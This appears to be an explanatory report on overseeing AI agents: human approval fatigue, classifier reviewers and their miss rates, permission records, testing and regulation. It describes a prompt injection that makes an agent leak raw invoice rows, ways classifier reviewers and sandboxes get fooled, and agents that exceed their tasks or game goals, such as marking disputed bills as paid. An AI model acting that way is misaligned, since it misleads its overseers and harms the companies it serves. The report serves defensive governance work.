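The reviewer could finish in about two hours by spending 15 seconds on each request instead of 30, but she would check each one less carefully. Asking her less often works better. If she approves only payments, her 95 requests take 48 minutes at 30 seconds each. If only one invoice in twenty needs her approval, she has about five requests and can spend five minutes on each, which is long enough to open the order and phone the supplier.

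### How people approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a planted permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

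Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, could explain that decline. Boredom could also explain it, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest clickers from the start. Testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its own product, so a similar test by someone else would be valuable.

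People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, spending roughly eight seconds on each decision.

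Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Supervising was also the participants' only task, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had much more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one bad request a month.

Many people stop reviewing actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 reports, and requests that didn't show what the command would do contributed in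 31.

Experienced users also move from approving actions to watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Watching is reasonable for code, because programmers can restore an earlier version, but it suits payments less well because they are harder to reverse.

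### What a request should show

A reviewer needs to know the exact action, its target, its effect, and whether anyone can undo it. The effect is the hardest to show because it may depend on something the agent did much earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example close to the invoice agent's job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

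| | A typical request | A reviewable request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send the report | Email the file report.csv |
| Target | The auditor | The auditor's address on file |
| Effect | Not shown | The file contains raw invoice rows; you asked for "summary totals only" |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not shown | No, not once the email has gone |

Hossain and colleagues tested how much presentation matters by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four designs. Two of the designs contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other combined the relevant ones into a statement of the request's effect.

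| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Neither design did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

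The best request design took twice as long to read as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours to read, so a company can use this design only if it sends few requests. Even with this design, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The statement of the effect also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues produce it from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. In a separate test, their monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A confident but wrong statement could mislead the clerk more than no statement, so she should be able to open the records behind it.

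IMDA advises keeping requests short and matching the type of reply to the decision. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, whereas a person reviewing a plan may want to edit it. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to write down their reasons before answering, partly to slow them down.

### How to tell whether the reviewer is paying attention

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how long they take. If a reviewer approves 99% of requests in two seconds each, she probably isn't reading them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, and a slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away from her desk. Comparing reviewers who handle similar requests helps, since one who rejects far fewer than the others may need a lighter load or more training.

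Planted test cases give a clearer answer because the company knows which requests are bad. It could occasionally show the clerk a request to pay a supplier using an account number that doesn't match the ledger. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's study.

A handful of planted cases isn't enough, because a clerk who catches 80% of bad requests has a 33% chance of catching five in a row (0.8⁵). Her chance of catching fourteen in a row is only about 4%. The company should spread the cases over the day, since her attention may fall as requests pile up. It should also track how many legitimate requests she refuses, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted case.

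### Approving a plan or a class of actions

Users examine plans much more critically than single actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger, but they are clearly reading the plans.

Approving a plan once works well if the work goes as expected. The clerk could approve "match these 40 bills and draft payments for those with an order". If the agent later finds a bill without an order, her approval doesn't cover it. She also couldn't tell from a plan to "send the auditor a report" that the file would contain raw invoice rows, so the company still has to check what the agent actually does.

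A person can also check the agent's work at chosen points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to ask for a check by weighing the time it takes against the time needed to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people, this reduced the time per task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The study did not compare it with approving every step.

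A person can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. IMDA describes Tencent's coding agent, which limits approval for file edits to one session but can remember approval for a shell command permanently within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the agent can ask for approval again.

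A user who approves a class of actions may allow far more than they intended. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Even one exact command can have different effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means.

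People are also reluctant to decide in advance. Yan asked some participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with other groups, but the preference for "ask" is notable without that comparison.

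Standing rules should work better for the invoice agent, because its actions are repetitive and the company can define narrowly which ones a rule covers. A rule for payments that match an order to the cent and go to an account unchanged for a year leaves little to interpret.

### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person decides instead.

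OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model, instead of the user, to review only those actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely. OpenAI's documentation says this changes the reviewer without giving Codex more permissions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

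Published error rates vary enormously with the test.

| Reviewer and source | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's first figures | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic in August | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | 253 actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
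| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The third row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test in April by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't review file edits inside a project. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review. The 81% is not an estimate for everyday work, because the requests were deliberately made unusually vague and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but people do sometimes give vague instructions.

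Vagueness also explains most of the misses in Anthropic's own 52 cases. The classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It might treat "sort out the packaging account" as permission to change the account number. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 requests a month and ten of them are harmful. At Anthropic's first rates, the second model would wrongly block about 40 harmless requests and let through about two harmful ones. A person who caught 13.6% of harmful requests would let through eight or nine. These rates come from coding, so the wholesaler would have to measure its own.

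In the experiment with planted commands, the testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little. But anyone with technical knowledge could recognise those commands as dangerous. The clerk may know that the packaging supplier has used the same bank for twenty years, which a second model would not know unless someone told it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

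The company also reports that, in an evaluation it commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without it. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation.

A reviewer that can observe an action's effects does much better than one that reads only the command. Wu and colleagues run each command in a sandbox, record what it changes, and give that record to the reviewer, which is a second model. They tested this on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, and on harmless copies of the same tasks. Without the record, 17.6% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the record, 7.8% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

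The invoice agent could try its ledger changes on a copy in the same way. It couldn't try a payment, because the sandbox can only undo what happens inside it. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there, a case the test did not cover.

When a second model approves a wrong payment, a person still has to answer for it. In one of IMDA's case studies, the business owner of an AI application remains accountable for its use and for ensuring adequate human oversight. At the wholesaler, that is the finance manager, who decided which requests the model may approve. It would be unfair to blame the clerk for a payment she never saw. The supplier does not promise that Auto-review will always be right. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled it into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security. Whoever is legally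 liable, the finance manager needs a record of which model approved each payment and under what policy, so that she can find similar mistakes and send those requests back to the clerk.

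## How do organisations put these controls into practice?

A company can buy every control described so far and still not know which of its agents they apply to. For a company that wants to run an agent, the practical advice in IMDA's framework comes down to eight steps:

1. List the agents.
2. Name an owner for each.
3. Score each use for risk.
4. Write a permission record, which sets out what the agent may do.
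5. Test that forbidden actions fail.
6. Release the agent in stages.
7. Monitor it.
8. Review it after any change of model, tool or data.

The framework includes case studies from companies that have put some of these controls into practice. The companies report on their own work, and most give no figures on errors, leaks or blocked actions. The case studies are therefore better evidence of which controls a company can set up than of how well those controls work.

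### The list and the owner

The wholesaler knows about the invoice agent its finance manager asked for, but it may not know about the assistant built into its customer database or the one a salesman has connected to his mailbox. IMDA recommends that a central system issue all agent identities and track their permissions, so that the company can remove identities it no longer needs. That system won't reveal agents that use a person's login. The company could find those by checking which outside connections employees have approved on their accounts and which software subscriptions they claim as expenses.

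A large company may never finish listing its AI agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio advises companies to start with the agent that can access data they must not lose, rather than wait for a complete inventory. This makes sense as long as the company keeps looking for other agents, since it may not have found the most dangerous one yet.

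PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the application meets a business need and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on access rights and data sources. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and monitors the application and manages model changes. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. At the wholesaler, the finance manager would be the owner, an IT contractor would advise on access, the software supplier would maintain the agent, and the clerk would check its work.

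Such a division can leave gaps. The developers may assume the risk team has checked a new data source, when the risk team saw only the original design. PwC's arrangement at least makes one person accountable for the whole.

### Scoring the risk

IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as access to sensitive data, and five that affect how likely a failure is, such as task complexity. Access to outside systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to those systems and pick up hostile text from them.

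Dayos, the automation company whose agent handles IT requests, sorted every type of request into one of three tiers based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the request and asks the user to confirm |
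| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes of permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

Dayos reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any tier.

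Password resets and access requests seem misplaced in the first tier, where Dayos counts every action as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset but can't take back what the impostor has already read. The user confirming the result would also be the impostor. Requests for access to sensitive systems probably belong in the second tier.

The same three questions work for the invoice agent's tasks.

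| Task | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the company undo it? | Can a person review each case? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a bill to an order | Low | Yes | No, there are 2,000 a month | The agent works alone, and ordinary code checks every entry |
| Reply to a supplier | Moderate | Not once the email has gone | Yes, about 200 a month | The agent drafts and the clerk sends |
| Pay a bill that matches no order | High | Rarely | Yes, about 100 a month | The clerk approves each payment |
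| Change bank details | High | The entry, but often not the payments | Yes, a few a month | The clerk does it herself |

The company should go by the worst answers rather than average them. Changes to bank details are few and easy to review, so an average would make them look safer than they are.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, has too many possible uses for AI agents to examine each one equally closely, so it sorts agents into five levels of agency. The levels are based on factors such as what the agents may do, which data they see and how closely people oversee them. Agents at low levels get a light review, and those at middle levels get an AI impact assessment. The company's enterprise architects review agents at high levels, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce policy while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until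 it is in place.

By default, MSD confines an agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's product, because the vendor tests the agent there but may not have tested it across several products. Under this rule, the assistant in the wholesaler's customer database could summarise a customer's orders but couldn't open the ledger. The wholesaler couldn't use the assistant for tasks that span both systems until someone had tested them.

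The Singaporean bank OCBC limits its agents to narrow tasks that help produce a draft. At its subsidiary Bank of Singapore, they read tax filings, property documents and dividend statements, and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. They start only when a fixed workflow triggers them and can't decide whether to accept the client. People check the financial information partway through and validate the final memo. These controls remove most of the risk that an agent will make a wrong change, but the agents still read some of the most sensitive documents a bank holds. The quality of the decision also depends on reviewers, who may approve a memo too readily because it reads well.

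### The permission record

A permission record turns the score into specific limits. It should also specify what enforces each limit, because otherwise nobody can tell which entries are only intentions. A full record for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Item | The entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settling suppliers' invoices | The owner's reviews; software can't fully check a purpose |
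| Owner | The finance manager, or her deputy when she is away | The login service won't renew an agent that has no current owner |
| Data allowed | Messages in the accounts mailbox; for the supplier on the bill, its name, open orders, agreed prices and whether the account number matches | The ledger search returns only these fields |
| Data excluded | Clerks' notes, other suppliers' prices, salaries, customer price lists, whole contracts | The search tool leaves them out, and the agent's identity has no other access to them |
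| Tools and limits | Mailbox reader, ledger search, payment form, reply drafts, and a sub-agent that can read one contract for 15 minutes; no browser or command line | A check outside the model refuses any other call |
| Changes allowed | Adding notes to invoices; drafting payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers on file | The payment form enforces the limit and takes the account number from the ledger |
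| Changes forbidden | Bank details, new or merged suppliers, deletions, the agent's own permissions | The ledger and the login service refuse these requests |
| Approvals | The clerk sends every reply. She also approves any payment that matches no order or goes to an account that has changed in the past year. No answer means no | The mailbox and the payment system hold each item until she responds |
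| Identity | An account of its own, with tokens that last five minutes | The login service |
| Expiry | 31 March, or earlier if the model changes | The login service disables the account |
| Budget | One payment per invoice and €200,000 a day in total; 15 tool calls per invoice; €40 a day for running the model | The payment system counts the money, and the agent's software counts calls and running costs |
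| Logs | Each call, the rule applied, the version of this record, and references to the documents opened | The outside check writes them to storage that the agent can't change |
| How to stop it | The clerk, the finance manager or IT disables the account, ends open sessions and cancels the four o'clock payment batch; the clerk then handles bills by hand | A drill every three months |

This is stricter than the grant the finance manager first considered, which let the agent read account numbers.

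The finance manager shouldn't fill in the data entries alone. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, says security staff often don't know whether a particular dataset suits a task. The people responsible for the data usually do. At the wholesaler, purchasing negotiates the prices, so it should help decide which ones the agent sees.

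Short data entries also require well-organised data. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota groups and tags its data by subject, so it can give an agent access to one area without opening the whole database, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges*. If the wholesaler's ledger can't return some fields without the others, someone has to build a narrower search tool before the record can work.

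If the company buys its agent, several entries depend on the supplier. IMDA suggests requesting a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls, and limiting how the agent is used if the supplier can't provide them. Scott recommends asking suppliers to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data that its task doesn't need. Some products block the request, while others only report it afterwards.

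The last entry works only if the clerk still knows how to process a bill. IMDA warns that people can lose such skills once an agent takes over, so the quarterly drill should include a day without the agent.

### Testing that forbidden actions fail

Someone should test every prohibition in the record by trying to break it. For OpenClaw, whose default settings are permissive, IMDA recommends that the company attempt disallowed actions and confirm that the restrictions hold before anyone relies on the agent.

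Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, ran a test of this kind at City Developments, a Singaporean property company, to find out whether an internal agent would give employees data they weren't entitled to see. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of data, for a total of 28 combinations. A tester whose account could access only property data would approach a forbidden subject over several messages, for example by asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would correct them or fill in hidden information. IMDA's account of the test doesn't include the results.

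Tests should cover an agent's steps as well as its final answer. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested a computer-use agent that filled in applications for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the applications didn't need, and it entered them in a significant number of cases. According to its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it had received. This gave the testers something specific to correct in its instructions. But a model's recorded reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why it acted, so they would still need to retest the agent after correcting them.

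### Release, monitoring and review

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is releasing coding agents in two phases. In the first, which began in October 2025, only GovTech staff could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems and without connecting to tools through MCP. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a way to connect to approved MCP servers. The second phase, which was starting when IMDA published the case in mid-2026, extends access to developers at other agencies and later to contractors.

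The invoice agent could spend its first phase drafting payments that nobody sends, while the clerk does the job as before and compares the results. The length of this phase depends on how rare serious mistakes have to be. If the agent handles *n* invoices without a serious mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean invoices, the rate could still be 1%, or 20 bad payments a month. To be reasonably sure the rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 clean invoices, which takes six weeks. Even then, the company will learn little about how the agent handles forged emails unless the testers include some.

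Organisations need to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert from a live agent. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent after serious ones until a person has looked into them. For the invoice agent, a refused search could wait for that review. An attempt to change bank details should pause the agent immediately, even though the ledger refused the change, because something has probably misled the agent.

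IMDA suggests matching the depth of a review to the change. Small edits to instructions need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents in use at companies, found that some teams ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. Changes to data are easier to miss. If someone adds a field for suppliers' health problems to the ledger, no alert will go off, so whoever changes the ledger should have to check the permission record.

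A review is also a good time to replace frequent approvals with a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they decide on agents' requests, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Refusals can also be ambiguous. If the clerk rejects a payment, she may object to that bill or to how the agent matches all bills of that kind, and only the second objection is a reason to change the record.

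### How far practice has got

Much of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Delinea sells identity security, Illumio sells software that limits the spread of attacks, and 1Password sells password management and is building a service that issues credentials to agents. All three benefit when customers believe they have a security gap. Two Help Net Security articles report on these surveys. *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* covers Delinea's 2026 survey but doesn't give its sample size, and *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* covers 1Password's survey.

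| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinea | IT and security leaders | They have a formal policy on the data that agents may access | 99.7% |
| Delinea | The same | They check access against the policy in real time | About 51% |
| Delinea | The same | They have no automatic way to remove access when a session ends | 42% |
| Delinea | The same | They can always trace access to sensitive data to whoever authorised it | 36% |
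| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | They can see how AI systems access data | 84% |
| Illumio | The same | They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Illumio | The same | Defining what an agent may do is one of their two main controls | About 25% |
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms | Agents reach data outside their approval | About 40% |
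| 1Password | Developers among them | They give agents persistent access to systems and secrets | 40% |

Delinea's figures show the gap between policy and enforcement most clearly. Almost every organisation has a policy, but only about half check that an agent is complying as it acts, and fewer than one in five noticed the latest breach of an agent's limits while it was happening. 1Password's respondents reported that agents accessed about twice as much data as anyone had approved. That estimate is based on the impressions of staff, many of whom may not know exactly what their agents read.

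In Illumio's survey, defining permitted actions ranked last among the main controls, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Guardrails built into the AI, external containment and human oversight ranked near the top. This result may exaggerate how much organisations neglect defining permitted actions, because respondents could name only two controls. Someone who chose external containment may well have defined permitted actions to set it up.

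Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than the individual percentages, because the same people answered both questions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives another example, from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% had done the work to verify it.

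Percentages from different surveys can hardly be compared. Delinea's figure for having a policy is 99.7%, but Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* cites an IBM study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, in which 68% had no AI governance policy in place. About half of that 68% were still writing one. The two studies asked different people about different kinds of policy, and IBM, like Delinea, sells security products.

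Counts of incidents vary just as much. Nearly half of the respondents in a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, reported unapproved actions by AI systems or agents in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). In Illumio's survey, three in four organisations had a security issue "or warning sign". In a study supported by the data security company Rubrik, 98% of organisations had disruptive agent-related incidents, AAP reports. These numbers probably depend more on how broadly each source defined an incident than on how dangerous agents are.

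#### Less commercial evidence

ISACA is a professional body that sells training but not security software. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38% of organisations had a comprehensive AI policy, 30% had a limited one and 25% had none. Among respondents, 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. In an earlier release from the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

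Government figures suggest that ordinary businesses have done less than those in the vendors' samples. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) collected data between August and December 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had security practices to manage the risks, and a third had no plans for any. The question covered AI in general, and businesses that are only considering AI have little to secure yet, so the figure for companies with live agents could be higher.

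Pan and colleagues, mostly from universities but also from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, have the most detailed evidence on how teams restrict their agents. They surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows with a set structure. Some agents could only read live systems, while other agents' changes had to pass checks in a sandbox before going live. Many teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage.

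These teams limit their agents more than the vendors' surveys suggest, but mainly to make them reliable. Only 3% ranked governance as their top development priority, compared with 38% for technical performance. Teams told interviewers that restrictions such as read-only access implicitly provided security. But agents with read-only access can still leak data, and 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

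The sample leans towards the researchers' own networks and the Americas, and the data are from April to November 2025. Practice has probably loosened since then. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

### Why organisations fall short

Setting up authentication and credentials for an agent takes longer than borrowing an employee's login, which takes minutes. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that the setup takes between one and ten days of engineering work for a typical agent at 43% of organisations. The figure comes from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

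Deadlines then push people towards the quicker option. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Delinea's *90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity Controls for AI*, an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, suggests that the pressure also comes from management. Amazon's cloud business interviewed 154 executives and found that slow approval leads people to use AI in secret (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). A strict process that takes six weeks can therefore leave a company with less control than a looser one that takes a day.

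Organisations can make controls easier to use without giving agents more access. After its first phase, GovTech replaced the complicated set-up on developers' own machines with the sandboxes built into the coding tools, which also let agents run some commands without asking each time. Jason Meller of 1Password argues that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing", or people won't do it. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% wanted faster authorisation and the same share wanted better control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

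Organisations disagree about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% aren't sure. In 1Password's survey, 5% of respondents said the agent itself is accountable. Only 19% of organisations in IBM's study coordinated their governance and security teams, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

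The experts also disagree about who should be responsible. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the security chief responsible for the limits. Meller would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible. At the wholesaler, both rules make the finance manager responsible. In a larger company, a sales director might approve an agent while an administrator gives it access to the whole customer database. Nandakumara's rule seems better for the outcome, since the director benefits and can cancel the project. But Meller's rule gives the administrator a reason to refuse an overly broad request, so a company could sensibly use Meller's rule for access.

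**Postponed limits.** Nandakumara describes organisations that plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but says "that day rarely comes". In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The plan fails because the agent becomes useful with broad access, and restricting it later might break something that works. Waiting is still a reasonable idea, since nobody knows exactly what a new agent will need.

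A company can avoid this by starting with narrow access that expires. The invoice agent's six-week trial would show which data it uses, and the finance manager would have to decide before its access expires on 31 March. She shouldn't simply allow everything in the trial's logs, though, because the agent may have read far more than it needed.

### What control costs and what it saves

Narrow permissions also make a company's agents less useful. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible, which lets them warn engineers when a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. The company is much stricter with an agent that talks to outsiders. That agent has a separate dataset, and employees vet the messages it receives.

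Overseeing an agent can take more time than the agent saves. In Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent*, 81% of respondents said their agents currently take more time to audit and monitor manually than they were meant to save. Rubrik sells software for governing agents and undoing their mistakes, so it has an interest in making manual oversight look burdensome. The result is still plausible for agents with small jobs, because much of the work of controlling an agent doesn't depend on how much it does.

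The invoice agent handles enough work to justify the time spent overseeing it. Suppose the clerk used to spend four minutes on each of 2,000 invoices a month, or about 133 hours. Under the permission record, she spends about 9 hours a month on five exceptions a day and 3 hours on 200 replies. Monitoring and updating the record take another 6 hours. Oversight therefore takes about 18 hours a month, leaving a saving of about 115 hours. If the agent saved only 15 hours before oversight, the company would be better off without it.

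At €30 an hour, the oversight costs €540 a month. Ten days of engineering at €600 a day, spread over two years, add another €250 a month. The controls pay for themselves if they prevent one wrong payment of €5,000 about every six months, or one of €1,500, the average invoice, about every two months. All these costs are invented, but a company can replace them with its own.

It is much harder to find out how many losses the controls prevent. The figure that seems most relevant comes from IBM's study, which found that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls (Joos, 2026, *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). But this needs a comparison with companies that had no incident. If 90% of those also had inadequate controls, the 92% would be almost no evidence that better controls help.

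The company therefore has to choose controls by weighing the worst plausible loss against the money and staff time each control takes. An agent that summarises public news for the sales team needs little more than an owner, an expiry date and a block on access to company data. For the invoice agent, the wholesaler should start by setting the ledger to block changes to bank details. If the ledger can restrict individual fields, that takes one setting and none of the clerk's time.

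## What do governments require, and who is liable?

Governments published a lot of advice on AI agents in 2026, but almost none of it binds companies that use them. Most of the rules that do bind the wholesaler are older laws on personal data, contracts and negligence, which apply whether a clerk or an agent does the work. This section assumes the wholesaler is in the European Union, since it pays in euros.

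| Text | Date | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | 22 January 2026, revised 20 May | No | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Six cyber agencies' guidance | 30 April 2026 | No | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
| NIST's work on agents | Since January 2026 | No | Mostly developers and large organisations |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 25 May 2018 | Yes | Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data |
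| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Yes, from those dates | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | From January 2026 (California) and January 2027 | Yes | Developers of the most powerful models |
| Australia's AI standards | Bill planned for 2027 | Not yet | Developers of the most powerful models |

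### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote guidance on the security of agentic AI systems with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April (Edwards, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, 2026).

| Category | What goes wrong | How it could affect the invoice agent |
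|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | It can read salaries because it logs in as the clerk |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets the system up insecurely | An add-on that nobody reviewed gets access to the ledger |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to reduce the number of unpaid bills, it marks disputed ones as paid |
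| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | It picks a malicious tool with nearly the same name as the real currency converter |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Three agents handled a wrong payment, and their logs don't fit together |

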